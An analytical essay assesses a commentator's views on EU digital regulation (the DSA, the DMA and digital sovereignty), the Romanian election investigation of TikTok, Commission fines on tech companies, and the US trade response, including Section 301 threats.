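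By May 2025 Scott thought the EU was starting to favour European companies, as its American critics had long said it did. In his essay on the EU's "Make Europe Great Again" approach, he argued that officials were now more willing to use public money, government contracts and sometimes digital rules to do so. He traced the change to the end of the previous Commission, which left office in late 2024, and cited its "overtly political" use of online safety rules against X and TikTok. Many Eastern European and Nordic officials wanted to keep the market open to outsiders, while many Western European officials wanted to promote European suppliers.

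The shift is part of a push for digital sovereignty, which aims to make Europe less dependent on foreign technology companies. In November 2025 Scott complained that the EU had discussed the idea for more than five years without defining it. France wanted national champions that could compete globally, while Germany preferred to work with allies. The two countries held a summit on sovereignty in Berlin one day before the Commission announced the Omnibus. Scott saw the two events as signs of rival strategies, one for more government intervention and the other for less regulation, and thought the EU had failed to combine them.

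After two weeks of conversations in Brussels, Scott reported in March 2026 that sovereignty had become an established priority, even among Eastern European and Baltic governments close to the US. Some officials wanted to use the DMA to weaken the largest American companies and make room for European ones. One way was to extend interoperability from messaging, where it already lets people on rival apps contact each other, to social media. Scott called the hope behind this strategy "somewhat naive". He thought it overlooked network effects (a service becomes more useful as more people join it) and the convenience and lower prices of bundled services.

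He predicted that the Commission would go on enforcing the DSA, but less vigorously on matters such as disinformation and platform design, while politicians turned to popular measures such as social media bans for teenagers. He attributed this partly to American attacks, but mainly to centre-right politicians who doubted the need for such rules and now held a majority in the EU's main institutions.

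### Romania and TikTok

Scott's clearest example of Brussels going too far is Romania's annulled presidential election of 2024. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate, had unexpectedly won the first round that November. The Constitutional Court annulled the election partly because of intelligence documents alleging foreign interference. In December, the Commission opened a DSA investigation into whether TikTok had failed to reduce risks to the election.

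The following May, in *Can we fix the digital transatlantic relationship?*, Scott wrote that the Commission had "over-stepped its role". He accepted that the DSA covers elections and did not believe the Commission was trying to change the result. He worried that a hurried investigation without published evidence made it easier for critics to claim that Brussels uses regulation against voters it disagrees with. That is a reasonable political warning, but it doesn't show that the Commission exceeded its powers. The court had annulled the election, and regulators usually open investigations to find evidence.

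In June 2026 Scott said he had been wrong "to a degree", because he had underestimated the scale of the operation and Russia's likely involvement. TikTok had since admitted that a network of 27,200 accounts, working through a seller of fake engagement, had mass-posted comments to promote Georgescu and a far-right party. Declassified Romanian documents described accounts that had been dormant for years and became active weeks before the vote. The documents blamed a hostile foreign state but didn't name Russia, so the link to the Kremlin remains an inference.

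Scott still thought the Commission had misused the DSA to try to "fix" a national political crisis, and noted that it had published no assessment of TikTok's role after about 18 months. The Commission was still asking TikTok for evidence in October 2026, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). This delay supports his complaint about slow enforcement better than his charge of overreach.

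CFG takes a more favourable view. After the investigation began, TikTok improved its labelling of political content, added 120 experts on manipulation and opened an in-app election centre for Romanian voters. CFG credits public pressure with pushing both the Commission and TikTok to act. An investigation can therefore change a platform's behaviour before the Commission reaches a decision, though these changes do not show what happened in 2024.

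### What the fines show

Scott wrote in February 2026 that Brussels would eventually have to act against some of Silicon Valley's biggest names or admit that its digital rules mattered less than its reliance on the US. The Commission has since imposed larger fines, though its biggest against an American company came under the DMA. The largest DSA fine listed here was against AliExpress, for failing to control the sale of unsafe or illegal products (Chávarri, 2026, *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*).

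| Date of fine | Company | Law | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Apple | DMA | €500 million |
| April 2025 | Meta | DMA | €200 million |
| December 2025 | X | DSA | €120 million |
| By July 2026 | Temu | DSA | €200 million |
| July 2026 | AliExpress | DSA | €550 million |
| July 2026 | Google | DMA | €890 million |

These fines total €1.59 billion under the DMA and €870 million under the DSA, which fits Scott's view that competition law was gaining ground. All the DMA fines fell on American companies, but Temu and AliExpress account for €750 million of the DSA total, which fits his observation that the Commission had publicly criticised more Chinese than American companies under the DSA.

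His March prediction about the DSA has proved less accurate. The AliExpress fine came four months later. In November 2026 the Commission provisionally found that TikTok's "For You" feed broke the law by drawing users into "rabbit holes" of similar videos, including ones about sadness or body image. The case concerns platform design, one of the areas where Scott had expected enforcement to fade. The Commission also accepted commitments from Meta to make it easier for Facebook and Instagram users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. If Meta keeps them, Europeans will see the kind of improvement Scott could not find in February.

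The European Commission's latest case against Meta, over scam advertisements, further supports his criticism. In its preliminary findings, the Commission said that the risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments, even where the company had identified it. Millions of these advertisements had been shown billions of times in the EU. The Commission opened its proceedings in April 2024 and, more than two and a half years later, has not decided whether to fine Meta.

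## How does he explain the response from Washington and Silicon Valley?

Scott attributes the American response mostly to commercial interest. He thinks US technology companies worry more about the EU's competition law and European digital taxes than about the censorship that politicians in Washington denounce. He accepts that US pressure has weakened enforcement of some EU rules, but he thinks European politics did more to weaken it.

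### From cooperation to conflict

In the spring of 2018, large American companies presented the GDPR as something they would share with everyone. Facebook had good reason to, because the public had just learned that it had improperly shared the data of 87 million users with a firm that worked to influence elections. Shortly before the law began to apply, Gulf Times reported that Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had told the US Congress he would extend the law's protections to users around the world. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised to update the company's privacy policies and controls worldwide, a smaller commitment than giving every user European rights. Both promises were voluntary, and companies would keep plenty of room to set their own standards until other countries legislated.

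By 2023 the US and the EU were also cooperating through the Trade and Technology Council, a regular meeting of senior ministers and commissioners. Scott told Hendrix that the council was supposed to repair some of the damage from Donald Trump's first term. He thought it could achieve most on practical matters that few voters noticed. For example, both sides were subsidising semiconductor factories, and a company such as Intel could tell Washington that Brussels had offered it billions and ask for more. If the two governments told each other what they were offering, they could check such claims and avoid a subsidy race. Scott also credited the council with quick agreement on export controls against Russia, because the officials already knew one another.

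Scott was less hopeful about the council's larger ambitions. He expected the two sides to struggle to agree on a voluntary AI code "beyond platitudes", and he noted that the people who tracked foreign disinformation on the ground had little part in the council's plan to counter it. He also wondered whether the council would outlast a change of American president. The council did not become a lasting forum for settling disputes, and ITIF, a Washington think tank that criticises the spread of EU rules, now considers it a failure.

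By May 2025, a few months into Trump's second term, Scott called the transatlantic relationship on technology the worst he had seen in 20 years. He blamed the loss of personal contacts as well as disagreement over policy. The two sides had often disagreed, but officials who had met at conferences and swapped phone numbers could calm things down informally. Those networks were now "on life support", and the Commission struggled to get high-level meetings in Washington for its digital officials. Some European governments wanted to work with US states such as California instead. Scott thought this unrealistic because few governments would openly bypass Washington.

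He still saw common ground in competition policy, child safety and technical standards, and thought competition was the most secure. American and European officials had come to believe that parts of Silicon Valley had abused their dominance to the detriment of consumers and smaller rivals, and that only aggressive enforcement, perhaps including break-ups, would fix it. They also shared the aim of keeping children safe, though Scott thought some American measures gave parents too much control and some European plans for age checks would undermine how the internet works. Standards bodies such as 3GPP, which sets global standards for telecommunications networks, could keep officials and companies talking while their political leaders quarrelled.

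Competition soon became the main area of dispute. Scott noticed that the White House stayed mostly quiet about the DMA fines on Apple and Meta that April. In September, however, The Washington Times (2025) reported that Trump was threatening a trade investigation over a $3.5 billion EU antitrust penalty against Google's advertising business. A week earlier, Scott (2025) had pointed out in *Trump Squares Off with Brussels Over its Digital Rulebook* that the EU's antitrust cases mirrored lawsuits by the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission. He was right that both sides saw the same problem, but an American government can believe that Google abuses its power and still object when Europeans fine it.

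### The charge of protectionism

American critics say the EU writes its digital rules to hold back US companies. ITIF's *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) makes this argument in the most detail and concentrates on the DMA. Five of the seven gatekeepers are American, as are nearly all the services the law covers. The only gatekeeper based in the EU is Booking.com, which the Commission added eight months after designating the first six.

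The DMA applies to companies based on size: those with an annual EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and a service with at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU. ITIF objects that the Commission does not have to prove that such a company dominates a market or that a banned practice has harmed competition. The company cannot defend the practice by showing that it helps competition. It may also have to redesign products and share data or technology with rivals, some of them Chinese, while European competitors below the thresholds do not have these duties.

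ITIF says a rule can discriminate "in design or application", so its argument does not depend on proving that European officials meant to harm Americans. It also counts the DMA's spread as part of the harm, because countries such as Brazil and South Korea have taken the law as a model, and it therefore sees the Brussels effect as one reason to retaliate.

In April 2025, Scott accepted that the DSA and DMA had disproportionately affected American companies, but said this was because those companies were the largest in the world and so more likely to distort markets or carry large amounts of illegal material. The EU was also investigating Chinese companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba. The laws also had aims within Europe, such as removing terrorist content directed at Europeans or making room for smaller companies from any country. When the Commission ordered Apple to open up its operating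 software, American rivals stood to benefit as well.

The evidence about Chinese companies supports him. ByteDance was already a gatekeeper in March 2026, when ITIF (2026) quoted Trump's assertion that digital taxes and market rules "give a complete pass to China's largest Tech Companies". The Commission has since fined Temu and AliExpress under the DSA.

Size is a weaker defence because, although it explains why the DMA covers American companies, ITIF objects to using size as the test at all. But the thresholds would apply equally to any European company that grew large enough, as they did to Booking.com. Scott and ITIF therefore largely agree on the facts but disagree about whether a law with neutral terms is discriminatory when foreigners bear most of its costs. Scott's earlier comments also complicate his reply, since he said in 2020 that the EU saw rule-making as its only way to compete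 with the Americans and the Chinese.

### A weapon after all?

Scott wrote his April essay during a tariff dispute, when some people in Brussels wanted to retaliate against American technology companies. He argued that the EU's digital rules were not designed as "a blunt weapon" for such disputes, and that the EU should neither use them as one nor trade them away. He noted that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had limited the EU's planned retaliatory tariffs to physical goods.

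Less than four weeks later, Scott wrote in his essay on the EU's turn inward that this turn included, in some instances, "the weaponization of the EU's digital rules". He dated the turn to late 2024, so it was already under way when he wrote the April essay. The two essays are compatible if the first is about what legislators intended and the second is about what some officials now want to do. But in the April essay he told American critics that they had misunderstood the rules, without mentioning that some officials had begun to prove them right. In May he wrote that European hostility to outsiders had been more myth than reality "until recently".

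He thought Washington had helped bring this about. American officials and executives had compared EU regulation to trade sanctions, and some people in Brussels concluded that if others were willing to use unfair tactics, they should be too. Even so, he considered direct retaliation against US technology companies unlikely at the time. By March 2026 he was describing European countermeasures aimed at Silicon Valley, including heavy tariffs and, in the worst case, bans on some digital services across the continent.

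### Censorship, competition and tax

The Trump administration's loudest complaint about the DSA is that it restricts Americans' free speech. Scott reported in August 2025 that the State Department had told its officials across the EU to argue for changes to the bloc's digital laws, and that the administration was reportedly considering visa restrictions on the Europeans who implement them. He considers the censorship claim unfounded. In his March 2026 newsletter, he called the attacks "red meat" in a culture war and said almost all the American technology giants cared more about the DMA and digital services taxes.

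These are national taxes on the revenue of large digital companies. France, for example, has charged companies such as Google, Amazon and Apple 3% since 2019 (Feng, 2026, *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*). European governments had held off on new ones while they negotiated a global standard through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Scott wrote that they revived their plans after Trump pulled out of that agreement.

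Scott gives no evidence from the companies for his ranking, but it makes commercial sense. A digital services tax takes a share of revenue regardless of how a company behaves, and the DMA can force changes to the products that earn the revenue. For example, €460 million of Google's DMA fine, more than half the total, was for how the company displayed its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results in search. The DSA could also reduce revenue when it affects product design, as in the Commission's case against TikTok's "For You" feed, because a less absorbing feed could earn a platform less from advertising.

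In March 2025, Scott predicted that the split between the US and other democracies over content moderation would force platforms to pick sides. He wrote that some, such as Meta, would do so happily, and others out of legal necessity or political calculation. He expected the strain to fall on employees who had to comply with online safety laws that their top executives publicly attacked.

So far companies have mostly avoided siding completely with Washington or Brussels. Meta, which Scott gives as an example of a willing partisan, has since made commitments to the Commission under the DSA. Google took a similar course on competition in July 2026. *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026) reports that after Google's DMA fine, a spokesman said the company had worked hard to comply with the law and thanked the US government for its "engagement". Companies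 can follow European law in Europe and still ask Washington to fight it, much as Scott expected of their staff and executives.

They also lobby in Brussels. In November 2025, Scott cited figures from two advocacy groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, that put technology companies' annual lobbying spending there at $174 million, about a third more than in 2023. The total covers the whole industry, not only American companies, and Scott warned that the EU's rules on disclosing lobbying spending are looser than Washington's. The total also doesn't show what the money achieved, and he observed that many of the biggest spenders still faced serious regulatory trouble.

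His August 2025 article suggests why money alone may not be enough. When the EU negotiated over tariffs on goods, several governments lobbied for exemptions for their own industries. None had much reason to do the same for Silicon Valley, except possibly Ireland and Luxembourg, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters. European publishers and telecoms companies that had lost money to Silicon Valley wanted the EU to take a hard line. With so little support from European governments, American technology companies have good reason to take their complaints to the White House, and Scott expected them to support a more aggressive American policy.

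### How much did Washington change?

Scott's account of US influence seems to shift between November 2025 and March 2026. In November he explained the Digital Omnibus as a response to the Draghi report. He mentioned American pressure only in connection with the summit on digital sovereignty, where US officials were warning European governments against an "anti-American" outcome. In March he counted American attacks on the DSA as a secondary cause of its softer enforcement, and said the complaints had reached the very top of the Commission.

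Scott may not have changed his mind, because he was explaining two different retreats. The Omnibus was meant to loosen AI and privacy law, while his March comments were about how strictly the Commission would enforce an existing law on platforms. The Draghi report is a plausible cause of the first retreat, but it would not explain leniency under the DMA well because, as ITIF points out, Draghi called for that law's "strong enforcement".

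American pressure and European politics are also hard to separate. A politician who already doubts the DSA has even less reason to defend it when doing so might bring tariffs on the country's exports. Scott raised this problem in March 2025, when he predicted American tariffs against a country that penalised a US social media company and saw no leader abroad clearly willing to defend online safety rules. His later judgement that internal politics mattered more rests on conversations in Brussels, and officials' views cannot establish what they would have done without the threats.

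Washington did get the Commission to discuss its digital rules. In August 2025 the Commission had insisted that these rules were never part of its trade talks, but by April 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, was saying that the two sides were discussing the DMA "really for the first time ever". The Commission still fined Google three months later.

The clearest concession that ITIF cites came from South Korea, which promised in a trade deal with the US not to discriminate against American companies in its digital services policy. CEPA had also found that foreign versions of the DMA were stalling partly because of American pressure. The US may therefore be able to limit the spread of EU rules even where it cannot change them.

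### The Section 301 forecast

In February 2026 the US Supreme Court struck down Trump's broadest tariffs, and the administration needed another legal basis for new ones. One option was Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the US retaliate against foreign practices that it finds unreasonable or discriminatory and that burden its commerce. The following month Scott wrote that he strongly expected Section 301 investigations aimed at the DMA and digital services taxes. He argued that earlier administrations of both parties had objected to these measures and that the measures fit the legal definition well. He also called this speculation and said there was still a long way to go.

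The prediction was more likely to come true than it sounded. In 2020 the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) had opened investigations into digital services taxes in several countries (USTR, 2020). In December 2025 it publicly threatened the EU with retaliation and named European companies that had long enjoyed access to the American market, including SAP, DHL and Mistral AI. Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* cites an anonymous source who said that the US was preparing a Section 301 investigation.

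A company can petition for an investigation, or USTR can start one itself. A committee from several government departments then reviews the complaint, holds public hearings and recommends a response. USTR must invite comments on any list of proposed penalties. The complainant has to show credible harm, but not the "material injury" that some other American trade laws require.

Both of Scott's targets drew threats that summer. In June Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new digital services taxes and singled out French wine, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules* (Foo, 2026) reported that 25 US lawmakers urged Trump on 21 July to open trade investigations into EU technology rules. The Commission fined Google two days later. Greer responded that the EU's fines on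 Google alone now exceeded 2% of the EU budget, a larger "contribution" than many member states make.

On 24 July Trump announced that the US would immediately open a Section 301 investigation into the fines. He predicted a substantial tariff and said the penalties would be "entirely reversed". The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), an American research group that thinks retaliation is probably justified, corrected him in *From Google Fines to French Wine*. It pointed out that only the EU's courts can overturn a Commission decision, and that Trump's figure for Apple's fines seemed to include an order for Apple to repay Ireland €13 billion in state aid, which was not a fine. The following week ICLE still described the investigation as "threatened", so Trump's announcement is better evidence that Scott had identified the right target than that the legal process had begun.

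The administration also used Section 301 in disputes unrelated to digital rules. On 24 July it imposed tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on imports from more than 60 countries, accusing them of poorly enforcing bans on goods made with forced labour (Superville and Binkley; Feng). On 25 November, USTR ruled that 14 economies had unfairly built up excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026). Feng (2026) reported in *特朗普政府再挥舞301关税大棒* that USTR proposed a 15% tariff on the EU, which it accused of using large-scale export financing to promote production. That rate matches the ceiling in the trade deal Trump and von der Leyen struck in July 2025. The Commission rejected the idea that Europe was a source of structural overcapacity. USTR has scheduled a hearing for 25 January 2027, so the tariff is unlikely to take effect before February or March.

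Scott had also predicted in March that any trade fight would probably be over physical goods, even if digital rules provoked it. The US sells Europe more services than it buys, so it can do more damage by taxing French wine and German cars. He described the American surplus in digital services and its deficit in other goods as "almost identical", but the figures he gave the previous August were $88.6 billion for the services surplus and $235.9 billion for the goods deficit. The larger goods deficit strengthens his point. Trump's threat against French wine also fits the prediction, although USTR's December warning mentioned fees and restrictions on foreign services as well. If the US does retaliate over the DMA, European exporters with no connection to technology could suffer much of the damage.
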